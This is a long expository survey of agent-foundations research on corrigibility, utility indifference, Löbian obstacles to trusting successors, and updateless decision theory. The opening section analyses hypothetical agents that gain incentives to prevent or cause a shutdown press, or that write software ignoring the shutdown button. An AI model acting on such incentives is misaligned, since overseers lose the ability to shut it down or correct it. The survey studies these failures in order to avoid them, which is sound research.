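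In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) look for an agent that shuts down when people press a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down does not work in general. If the reward is too low, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if the reward is too high, the agent has a reason to make them press it.

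They therefore examine utility indifference, a method based on work by Stuart Armstrong. The agent has a normal utility function U_N and a function U_S that rewards shutting down. Its utility after first action a₁ is U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The correction f makes the two cases equally valuable in expectation, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the press. But it also removes any reason to preserve the shutdown behaviour. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and software that obeys the button takes slightly longer to write:

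| Software | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Correction f | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent writes software that ignores the button, no matter how likely a press is. f compensates the agent more when the result of a failed shutdown is worse. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any amount of U_N, however small, to preserve its ability to shut down. The goal-preservation theorem does not apply here because f depends on the agent's first action, including any modification to itself, which violates the theorem's third premise.

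The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button means heads, so the agent values the plan at 10. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. They consider the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until the press cannot also sacrifice any U_N to keep the button working. Telling it to preserve the button above all else would not solve this either, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

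*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) is a later reply that uses the incentive to preserve goals. It puts the provision for correction into the reward function and gives the agent a realistic way of judging successors. A successor with a different reward function then scores lower, so the agent has a reason to keep the function and the provision in it. The agent can still fail to preserve its reward function, as it does in some of the paper's simulations. Even if it preserves the function, the physical button may stop working, because an agent that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button may have no reason to repair a broken wire.

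## The Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor

The goal-preservation theorems describe agents that can tell how well a modified version of themselves would do. An agent that relies on formal proof often cannot tell this, even when its successor would reason exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent tiles if it builds a slightly better version of itself, which builds a slightly better version, and so on. According to the reference entry *Tiling agents*, trust in such a chain comes from a formal proof that the later agents' conclusions will be true.

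An agent that cannot find such a proof may have a reason to replace its own method of reasoning. Any safety guarantee that depends on that method could then fail.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's set-up, an agent performs an action only if its theory proves that the action is compatible with the agent's goal. Otherwise it does nothing, which they assume is harmless. Building a successor is an action, so the agent needs a proof that the successor will behave well.

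Suppose the goal is to keep a factory intact. The parent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) and could build a successor that has more computing power and also acts only on PA proofs. For each action b, let g(b) be the sentence "if the successor performs b, the factory stays intact".

1. PA proves from the successor's code that if the successor performs b, then □g(b).
2. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove g(b) for every action b.
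3. Line 1 would be enough if PA also proved □g(b) → g(b). Whenever the successor performed b, g(b) would be provable and therefore true, and the factory would stay intact.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □g(b) → g(b) only if it already proves g(b).

So the parent gains nothing from knowing how careful the successor is. It still has to prove g(b) separately for each action, and it cannot do this for a harmful one. Let b be burning the factory down, and suppose the successor does this exactly when it finds a proof of g(b). Since burning destroys the factory, g(b) is true exactly when the successor never does it, that is, when PA has no proof of g(b). The sentence g(b) is therefore equivalent to its own unprovability, like Gödel's sentence. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove g(b), so the successor never burns the factory down and g(b) is true.

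An outside observer who accepts that PA is sound can see that the successor will never burn the factory down. The obstacle concerns proofs that the parent has not seen, because the parent could check the steps of any proof the successor showed it and reach the same conclusion.

### Why the parent cannot just simulate

The obstacle would disappear if the parent could run the successor in advance and see each of its proofs. But the parent would then have to do all of the successor's thinking before building it, which would leave little reason to build it. The successor may also face situations the parent cannot foresee.

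Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt the Vingean principle, which requires a parent to trust its successor from general facts about it, without predicting its particular actions. They named it after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who observed that writers cannot work out what a character much smarter than themselves would do. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did, but they had good reason to expect strong moves.

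In the logical setting, the principle means that the parent may prove statements about every action the successor could take but may not derive which one it will take. For example, the parent may verify that the successor's motors move only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. Line 1 expresses this kind of fact, so the principle rules out the easy way around line 3.

### A chain that runs out

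A stronger theory can prove the missing conditional for a weaker one. Let R₀ be PA, and form each Rₙ₊₁ by adding to Rₙ the axiom "for every number a, if Rₙ proves φ(a), then φ(a)" for every formula φ(x). These theories are stronger than PA+1, PA+2 and so on, which add only consistency statements. An agent that reasons in R₃ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in R₂, but not one that acts on proofs in R₃.

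| Generation | Theory it uses | Strongest theory in the sequence that it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R₃ | R₂ |
| 2 | R₂ | R₁ |
| 3 | R₁ | PA |
| 4 | PA | none |

The fourth generation cannot approve another successor that reasons in PA, so the chain has to stop or continue with a theory weaker than PA. Later agents can also prove less mathematics. PA proves that for each starting number there is a PA proof that the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches 0. R₁ can therefore conclude that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, which PA cannot prove. If a plan depends on a program that computes the Goodstein sequence from a given number and halts when it reaches 0, the first three generations can prove that the program always halts, but the fourth cannot.

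Starting with a much stronger theory only delays the end of the chain of successors. The union of all the Rₙ proves that each of them is sound, so an agent that uses it can approve a successor with R₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. But the agent has to pick a particular n, and after that only n further steps remain. Logicians can extend the sequence through the infinite ordinals, which continue past the counting numbers, but the chain still ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

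*A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* alternates between two theories instead of moving to a weaker theory with each successor. In each round, the agents have to work out what a given program returns. Agent A reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and it delegates the work to a program B. B finds the answer by searching for a PA proof, then names A as its successor, so the next round starts with the stronger theory again. A does not need to trust reasoning in its own theory. It ignores its input when it chooses a delegate, so every later copy of A runs the same search and chooses the same B. This also means that A can never choose a better delegate based on what it has learned.

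### An endless sequence of theories

Some simpler repairs fail because of Löb's theorem. For example, one could weaken the test for an action b to a condition ψ(b), which holds if b is safe or if PA proves ψ(b). PA then proves □ψ(b) → ψ(b) from the definition. By Löb's theorem, it also proves ψ(b) for every action b, so the agent would approve any action, including burning the factory down.

Another repair lets an agent act if b is safe, or provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on to any finite depth. But the parent knows only that the successor has proved that some such depth exists. To conclude that one exists, the parent would have to trust the successor's proof.

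A more promising idea is to use an infinite sequence of theories, but these theories are all inconsistent. Each theory Tₙ consists of PA and axioms stating that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. The first agent uses T₀ and approves a successor that uses T₁, which approves one that uses T₂, and so on. To prove this inconsistency, let I be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves I.
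2. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because its axioms say that Tₙ₊₁ proves only truths.
4. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is what I states.
5. PA can carry out this argument, so PA ⊢ □I → I, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ I.

Since PA is sound, I is true.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this argument by making the new axioms of Tₙ apply only if the number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, a standard system of set theory much stronger than PA. For any particular n, PA can prove that this condition holds, so each Tₙ still proves that the next theory is sound. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would prove ZF consistent. The argument about I needs the condition for every n at once, so it no longer works.

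The guarded theories are consistent if ZF is. A contradiction in T₀ could arise only if its guard held and T₁ proved something false. T₁ could prove something false only if its own guard held and T₂ proved something false, and so on without end. A contradiction in T₀ would therefore imply that every guard holds and that ZF is consistent. A theory only slightly stronger than PA can formalize this argument, so it would prove ZF consistent from the contradiction. ZF can prove whatever that theory proves about numbers, so ZF would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

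However, T₀ proves a falsehood. The argument about I still works on the assumption that no guard ever fails, so T₀ refutes that assumption and proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that uses T₀ can approve an endless line of successors, but it also accepts that a contradiction in set theory occurs somewhere along that line.

### The procrastination paradox

That falsehood can affect what the agents do. Suppose someone has to press a button, and it does not matter when. The agent at step n can press it or leave it to a successor. Each agent prefers to put the task off, so it defers if its theory proves "if I defer, somebody will eventually press the button", and otherwise presses it.

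Let the agent at step n use the guarded theory Tₙ. It can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I defer. The next agent will look for a Tₙ₊₁ proof that it can safely defer.
2. If it finds no proof, it will press the button.
3. If it finds one, it will defer. But Tₙ₊₁ proves only truths, so somebody will press the button later.
4. In either case, somebody will press the button.

This is a valid proof in Tₙ, so the agent defers. Each later agent defers for the same reason, so nobody ever presses the button. Each theory is consistent but has proved something false. In every model of T₀ somebody presses the button, but only at a non-standard step, which comes after all the ordinary numbers.

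The argument uses only one property of the guard, that it lets each agent trust the next, so it applies to any computable, endless sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound. It shows that such theories cannot all be sound. The problem does not arise in a finite chain such as R₃, R₂, R₁, PA, because the last agent has no theory left to trust and presses the button.

In a 2014 paper on self-improving agents embedded in space and time, Benja Fallenstein and Soares treat the Löbian obstacle and the paradox as opposite failures that a satisfactory method has to avoid. Agents facing the obstacle trust their successors too little to approve obviously safe changes, while the paradox arises when agents trust their successors so much that they can put off an important task forever.

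### An unknown amount of trust

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets every generation use the same theory, PA_κ. It adds to PA a symbol κ for a natural number about which the theory says nothing more. For every formula φ, it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and PA_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

So an agent can trust a proof in its own theory, but the conclusion it draws is about a number one smaller.

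The method suits goals that require something never to go wrong. Each agent acts only if PA_κ proves that after the action, nothing will go wrong for κ steps. A parent can approve a successor that follows the same rule. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. If κ is above 0, the successor will act only after proving that nothing will go wrong for κ steps from when it takes over. By the axiom, the parent can conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 of those steps. The parent checks the present step itself, which brings the total to the κ steps its own rule requires.

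PA_κ is consistent because its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything PA_κ proves is true when κ is n, so φ(n) is true whenever PA_κ proves φ(κ). This is what the new axioms mean when κ is n + 1, so they are true in that case too. By induction, they are true for every value of κ. A proof in PA_κ that nothing will go wrong for κ steps therefore guarantees safety for any finite number of steps.

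These agents therefore also cannot procrastinate, because if PA_κ proves that somebody will press the button, somebody will. But they can no longer delegate in some cases where it would be useful, because κ might be 0, and then the axioms give no reason to trust a successor. An agent has to press the button itself unless it can work out directly that its successor will.

It is also unclear what κ could mean to an agent. People outside the system know that κ can be as large as they like, but the agent treats it as a number that might run out at the next step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present the method as a technical demonstration that this kind of trust is possible, and do not propose PA_κ as a realistic agent's beliefs.

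### Models instead of a number

Fallenstein and Soares also worked on versions that use models of set theory. No theory can define truth for its whole language, but set theory can define truth in a model that is itself a set. If all the axioms of a successor's theory are true in such a model, then so is everything the successor proves. The parent also needs to know that the sentence it cares about, such as "the factory is intact at step 5", means the same inside the model as outside. It can then conclude that the sentence is true if the successor proves it.

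Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented this kind of reasoning in 2015 in HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. Higher-order logic cannot prove that it has a model of the required kind, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They therefore assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite number so big that standard set theory cannot prove it exists, and use this assumption to construct a model of higher-order logic inside HOL4. Given a sentence φ, their software proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside. If φ is provable, it is true in the model because the logic is sound, so φ itself follows.

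So far, this is still a stronger theory proving a weaker one sound. To let parent and successor reason in the same way, Fallenstein and Kumar extend the method to what they call model polymorphism, which assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Roughly, each agent proves its claims on the assumption that there are at least k large cardinals, with k left as a variable. A parent that assumes one more large cardinal than its successor can construct a model in which the successor's assumption holds, and can therefore use the successor's conclusions. The variable k has much the same role as κ, and an agent still loses one level each time it trusts a successor.

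The implementation shows that a machine can carry out the step from "φ is provable" to φ in full detail, in the rich language that engineers already use to verify software. It does not provide the proofs about an actual agent's actions that the step would be applied to, and it depends on assumptions that ordinary mathematics cannot justify.

### Chocolate

The methods so far change the agent's theory. Another approach keeps the theory and changes what the agent has to prove about its successor. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* studies this approach with a program X that is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. The designer wants every program in every chain of accepted successors to take the chocolate.

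A program that takes the chocolate and refuses all successors meets this condition, and so does one that accepts only exact copies of itself, but neither allows any improvement. A program that accepts Y whenever PA proves that Y meets the condition cannot accept itself, because of the Löbian obstacle.

The post solves this by comparing the successor with X. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses it, and so on. X takes the chocolate, and it accepts a successor Y if PA proves that, for every n, Y can lose in n steps only if X can. This is trivial when Y is X, so X accepts itself. It also accepts every program that PA proves to meet the original condition.

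If PA is sound, X never loses. X cannot lose in one step because it takes the chocolate, so no program it accepts can lose in one step. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, so no program it accepts can lose in two, and so on. A simpler variant accepts Y if PA proves that Y both takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept.

James Payor returned to this problem in May 2025 in *Working through a small tiling result*. He calls a bot good if every bot in every finite chain of accepted successors that starts with it takes the chocolate. This is equivalent to

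good(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, good(Y).

His first bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y if □good(Y). To accept itself, it would need a proof that □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y. But if Y is a bot that refuses the chocolate, good(Y) is equivalent to a contradiction, so the proof would establish □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, the theory would then be inconsistent.

Payor's repair adds one box to the definition:

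good′(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □good′(Y).

The new bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y if □good′(Y). For this bot to be good′, □good′(Y) must imply □good′(Y) for every Y. This is a tautology, so the theory proves it and the bot accepts itself. The parent only has to show that there will be a proof of safety whenever a new successor comes along, not that the proof will be correct.

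The definition refers to itself only inside a box operator. A commenter worried that many different predicates might satisfy it, and that bots built with different ones would not trust each other. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

The new bot accepts every successor that the first one accepts, and it also accepts the first bot, which could not accept itself. However, it rejects a bot that accepts Y when it finds a proof that good′(Y) is provable. To approve that bot, it would have to prove □□good′(Y) → □good′(Y), and Löb's theorem blocks this just as it blocked the proof of □good(Y) → good(Y). So the new bot still does not trust its own theory in general; the extra box just happens to match the proof search that the successor will carry out.

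The theory also cannot prove that good′ bots are good. To get from good′(X) to good(X), one follows a chain of successors and at each link infers that what is provable is true, which requires soundness. The bot's builders have to judge for themselves that the theory is sound, as they do for the bot that compares losing steps. Payor calls the fix brittle and specific to this problem, and says that others had proposed the idea about 13 years earlier. He thinks the obstacle arises because a proof of fixed length has to certify future proofs of every length, and he hopes that a better theory of proof lengths, which he does not yet have, would make the fix unnecessary.

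### Beliefs outside the logic

Some people doubt that there was ever an obstacle. One critic argues that every agent that acts on its proofs already believes, outside its logic, that its symbols match the world. Correct reasoning can't guarantee this. For example, a chess program whose rules leave out castling can reason without error and still be wrong about the game. The agent has to assume that its symbols match the world and test that assumption by experience. It then has the same reason to rely on proofs in the same logic from anyone else, including a successor, as it has to rely on its own. The critic adds that a definition of trust must be faulty if agents that satisfy it cannot trust themselves.

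Demski replied by asking how this agent would behave differently from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's. If its belief that the logic L is sound doesn't affect its decisions, it will still refuse to build the successor. If the belief does affect them, the agent in effect reasons in a stronger logic, L plus the claim that L is sound. It can then trust a successor that uses only L, but not one that also believes L is sound, so it still cannot trust an agent like itself.

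Demski distinguishes what an agent tacitly uses from what it explicitly endorses. An agent built on L uses L whenever it acts, much as a person can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. To delegate to a successor, it must endorse L as a reliable guide to the successor's actions, including those based on proofs it has not seen. In the original set-up, the agent uses L but cannot endorse it. The critic accepted Löb's theorem and the paper's proofs, but argued that trusting another agent should require only accepting its proofs in L, and that whether it then acts acceptably on those proofs is a separate problem. Demski replied that the purpose was to make delegation possible. Years later, he conceded that he had been too stubborn in insisting on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

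As the critic says, Löb's theorem does not stop a designer from building an agent that approves any successor with the same proof checker. But the button example shows why such a rule needs care. The rule is safe when L is sound if it covers only successors that act strictly on proofs in L, but those successors are not allowed to use the rule themselves, so they have less freedom to delegate than their parent. If successors are allowed to use the rule too, each can leave the button to the next, and once again nobody presses it.

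## Trusting a successor by expected utility

An agent that acts only on proofs has to establish that whatever its successor concludes is true, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility only has to expect that leaving the successor alone will turn out at least as well as changing it. Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem fails for probable belief suggested that trusting a successor might be easier for the second kind of agent, but he did not show that any agent would do so. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove three theorems in which agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT) trust their successors, though they call the results mathematical sketches.

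Demski and Garrabrant divide an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment, the trustor, trusts another, the trustee, if it would not prefer to modify the trustee given the chance. Trust, like reflective stability, depends on which modifications are available. The two agent-moments usually belong to the same agent at different times, and Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals. But the definition also applies to separate agents. An AI trusts the people who might shut it down, in this sense, if it has no wish to interfere with them, which is one way to describe corrigibility. The theorems use a single prior and a single utility function, so they do not cover a trustor and a trustee that want different things.

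A self-modifying action forces the agent to take certain actions in response to certain later observations. Each self-modifying action has a lookalike that appears identical from outside but doesn't modify the agent. The effective policy eff(π) replaces every self-modifying action in the policy π with its lookalike and specifies the actions that the self-modification would have forced. Suppose a robot's policy is to rewire itself on Monday so that it turns left on Tuesday instead of right. Its effective policy is to pretend to rewire itself on Monday and turn left on Tuesday.

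### Fairness and coordination

The theorem for UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once, assumes only that problems are fair, so that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A self-modifying policy π has the same effective policy as eff(π), which contains no self-modification, so the two are equally good. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. It may still modify itself when indifferent, as may the agents in the other two theorems.

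This result involves no real trust, because a single calculation fixes every action in advance and no agent-moment has to rely on another. Fixing every action in advance is also unrealistic, since a powerful agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time and may be unsure what it will do in other situations.

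UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself, which gives it a reason to change. The second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. The game with red and green buttons violates this, because pressing green twice is the best policy but pressing red can look better in each round.

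Given this assumption, suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By fairness, the effective version of its policy is equally good, so by Policy Coordination the lookalike must seem at least as good as the self-modifying action, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this either. The agent trusts its other decisions because the theorem assumes it thinks well of them, and nothing about how it makes decisions supports that opinion.

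### Reasoning about one's own decision rule

In the third theorem, the agent knows which rule it will use later and concludes from this that it has no reason to interfere. Suppose it is playing chess by post. Today it can leave its code alone or hard-wire tomorrow's move, which would waste some time and lower its chance of winning by 0.01. Tomorrow it can move its bishop, knight or queen, and its prior gives these moves a 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 chance of winning. It has not yet worked out which of the three is highest. The theorem makes five assumptions:

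- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes exactly one other decision, and the action it forces is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: hard-wiring a move today is worth exactly as much as pretending to hard-wire it and then playing it anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: take the best combination of an action today and an action tomorrow. If the agent supposes only that tomorrow's action will be the one from that combination, whichever it is, and acts as well as possible today, it expects at least the utility of the best combination.
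- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the action that looks best for tomorrow on its own is also the one in the best combination.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility by UDT 1.0's rule.

Let m be an action today that forces action b tomorrow, and let m̂ be its lookalike. Write E[x, y] for the expected utility of doing x today and y tomorrow, and E[x] when the agent supposes only that it does x today. Let J stand for "the action from the best combination, whichever it is" and D for "the action that looks best on its own, whichever it is". If x ranges over actions that are not self-modifying, then

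E[m] = E[m̂, b] ≤ max_x E[x, b] ≤ max_{x,y} E[x, y] ≤ max_x E[x, J] = max_x E[x, D] = max_x E[x].

Here is the same chain for an agent that considers hard-wiring the knight move:

| Plan | Why it is at least as good as the plan above | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wire the knight move | | 0.59 |
| Pretend to hard-wire it, then play it anyway | Fine-Grained Fairness | 0.59 |
| Leave the code alone and play the knight | Not pretending saves time | 0.60 |
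| Leave the code alone and play the queen | The queen is the best move | 0.70 |
| Leave the code alone and play the move from the best combination | Faith in Joint Argmax | at least 0.70 |
| Leave the code alone and play the move that looks best on its own | Action Coordination | the same |
| Leave the code alone | Knowledge of Decision Procedure | the same |

The last step works because supposing something the agent is already certain of changes nothing. The argument applies to every self-modifying action, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

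The agent reaches this conclusion from a general fact about its later self, without knowing which move it will make. The Vingean principle requires this kind of trust. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues also declines to modify itself. It can adopt any policy at any step, but it correctly accounts for how each modification would change its later actions. Demski and colleagues require less foresight but allow far fewer modifications.

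### Testing the assumptions

The assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to violating the Vingean principle. A sensible player that has not compared the three moves might expect a 0.65 chance of winning from whichever one it ends up choosing. It would then prefer to hard-wire the queen move, which gives a 0.69 chance. To satisfy the assumption, the player must already expect at least a 0.7 chance before comparing the moves. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

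The assumption sets no upper limit, however, so an overconfident player that expects a 0.9 chance of winning also satisfies it and leaves its code unchanged. The theorem therefore shows when an agent will trust its later decisions, but not that this trust is justified.

Limited Self-Modification is a severe restriction. An agent that rewrites its code usually changes what it would do in many situations, as when it repairs a fault in its vision or replaces UDT 1.0 with UDT 1.1. The formal model also requires every modification to work with certainty and excludes modifications that inspect the current policy and change it accordingly. So the theorem does not cover the harder problem that Demski and Garrabrant describe, in which an agent builds a successor more intelligent than itself.

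Demski and colleagues expect that the restriction can be much weaker, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

Action Coordination excludes the button game. An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues put in an appendix, made the stronger assumption that fixing one action never changes which other action is best. Packing for a holiday violates that assumption, because the mountains are the best destination if the agent packs skis, and the beach is best if it packs a swimsuit. Action Coordination allows this case as long as the destination that looks best before the agent has packed is also part of the best combination.

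Fine-Grained Fairness assumes that an agent values the same future act equally, no matter who decides on it or when. This assumption can fail even when nobody punishes an agent for how it thinks. Suppose a programmer can either make an AI cooperate with other AIs in a thousand years' time or leave the choice to the AI. The programmer's decision is evidence about what other people do, while the AI's later decision is evidence about what other advanced AIs do. An agent that treats its actions as evidence may therefore value the AI's cooperation differently depending on who decides and when.

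Finally, the proof places one expectation inside another, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Reflective probability functions allow this in principle, but no program can compute one. Demski and colleagues therefore want to repeat the argument for an agent that is still unsure about the results of its own calculations, such as a logical inductor.

### Updatelessness with a bad prior

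A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so an updateless agent that uses one needs to rely on its later, better beliefs in most situations, but still pay in cases like counterfactual mugging. Demski and colleagues use their version of counterfactual mugging with practice tosses to explain when UDT does both.

If the agent's probability of heads is h, a policy of paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive when h is below 10/11. A run of ten heads in ten practice tosses has a prior probability of 1/11 and raises h to 11/12, so paying after it costs $10 × 1/11 × 11/12 in expectation, or about 83 cents. The benefit depends on what Omega considers:

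- If Omega considers only what the agent would do after ten heads, paying earns $100 × 1/11 × 1/12, or about 76 cents. The agent refuses.
- If Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying across all practice results, then paying after ten heads as well raises that probability by 1/11 in every case where the final toss lands tails. This is worth $100 × 1/2 × 1/11, or about $4.55. The agent pays.

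In general, let φ be the supposition that the agent takes some action after observing o₁. Its expected utility is a sum over everything it might have observed:

E[u | φ] = Σ_o p(o | φ) E[u | φ, o].

If φ has almost no effect on the probabilities of the observations, or on the expected utility after any observation other than o₁, then only the term for o₁ matters, and the agent acts as if it had updated on o₁. A UDT agent therefore behaves like an ordinary learner unless it believes its action affects what happens in other cases.

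Demski and colleagues want the same to hold when an agent learns by thinking. An arbitrary early belief about a digit of π would then do little harm, because the agent would normally act on the digit once it had computed it. They have not found a way to guarantee this. Bayesian logical induction supplies a set of possible observations, but its rules still permit an inductor that assigns probability 1 to its prices never changing, and therefore probability 0 to every change that actually occurs. They suggest also requiring that the expected values of two quantities always add up to the expected value of their sum.

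Earlier attempts ran into similar trouble. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* names two obstacles to a decision theory for logical inductors: reasoning sensibly about actions the agent does not take, and defining what it means not to update on logical facts. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that was updateless about which logical theory it was in, but not about the results of computations.

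*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes running an inductor briefly and using its prices to choose a rule for acting on the prices from a longer run. By the post's own account, this gives little of the insight one would want from a real solution. The short run must be long enough to produce sensible prices, but end before the agent learns the facts it should not update on. In 2023 Demski and Martín Soto worked out conditions under which one can define a version of UDT for logical inductors. According to Demski and colleagues, that version is not very good, and the work did not lead to a tiling theorem.

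In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) doubts that any general solution exists. Yudkowsky objected in the discussion that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed but said that the past self must still decide which later actions may depend on which information. Allowing more dependence helps the agent respond well, but it can also let others exploit the agent. No rule determines the right balance independently of the agent's prior, so updateless agents with different priors may fail to coordinate.

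A commenter suggested an agent that updates on computations but not on observations. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, though it would lose money if someone based a counterfactual mugging on a digit of π. Soto answered that there is no sharp line between computations and observations, and that other agents might still gain by refusing to update on logic. The commenter was willing to accept some such losses.

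### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent's prior can also leave out a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed that when an agent thinks of a new possibility, it should work out what prior it ought to have had from the start and follow the policy that looks best under that prior. A closed-minded agent would keep to its original plan.

One example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who predicts her policy perfectly. If her policy is to keep going whatever happens, the driver swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when the driver keeps going, the driver keeps going and she gets −1. A crash gives her −10. Alice therefore commits to keep going. Then she sees the other driver keep going too, and realizes for the first time that some drivers never swerve. If she should have given such drivers a probability of one half, the policy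 of keeping going is worth −5 and the policy of swerving in this situation is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves, as she would for any probability above one tenth.

But an ordinary driver can foresee this and keep going to give her the idea. Alice then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general both follow the policy that looks best from its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the exploitable policy, since an agent following the safe one can crash into a driver who really never swerves. They add that an open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded, for example if other agents find a fixed policy easier to predict and so take its commitments more seriously.

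*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) extends the idea from priors that omit possibilities to priors that give weight to bad ones. Suppose a UDT agent initially gives probability one half to living in a world where lizards generously reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. The agent then refuses them on Earth, however much evidence it has that it lives there. A broad prior contains many strange worlds, so UDT may never learn to act sensibly in the real one. One critic replied that other imaginary worlds would reward the opposite behaviour and cancel the effect. Demski conceded that he had overstated the case, but he doubts that everything cancels.

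The same difficulty affects an AI that is meant to learn what people value. Suppose it gives equal probability to a world where only puppies have value and one where only rainbows do. Rainbows are easier to make, so filling a world with them scores 100 if they have value, while filling it with puppies scores 90 if puppies do. If the score under each hypothesis includes only what the AI makes in that world, the AI does best by finding out which world it is in and adapting, which averages 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. But if each score also includes what the AI would have made in the other world, always making rainbows scores 200 under the rainbow hypothesis and 0 under the puppy hypothesis, for an average of 100. Adapting still averages 95, so an AI using UDT makes rainbows even when it can see that people value puppies.

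One remedy treats possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose an agent has $500, and Omega may ask it for $100 up to five times, all based on the same coin toss. For each payment the agent would make, it gets $10,000 if the coin lands the other way. UDT pays every time. An agent that instead maximises the product of its final wealth in the two outcomes pays only twice, because $300 × $20,500 is slightly more than $200 × $30,500.

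Critics answer that any departure from UDT gives an agent a reason to modify itself, and that nobody can say in general which updates are safe, since someone might punish any update. When Demski wrote the essay, he could reply that no tiling theorem for UDT existed. The 2025 theorems weaken this reply for problems that meet their assumptions, but they also make the concern about priors more pressing. All three theorems use the agent's own prior to evaluate every policy, whatever that prior contains, so an agent that believes in the lizards can be just as stable as one with a sensible prior.

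### Trust between inductors

Demski has since moved away from these questions. An earlier profile by MATS, a programme in which researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety, describes a plan to start with the simpler case of an agent trusting itself. A later version, MATS's *Abram Demski*, says he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and wants a model closer to what happens in AI companies. He asks when a logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress should trust another representing the progress of AI. Both update in the ordinary way on what they learn.

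A logical inductor's trust in its own later prices does not extend to another inductor. *What comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post by Demski, describes work with Anson Berns that adapts results from a philosophy paper, *Deference Done Better*. That paper defines deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own. Deference resembles the kind of trust in which the trustor would not modify the trustee, but it allows the two to have different beliefs.

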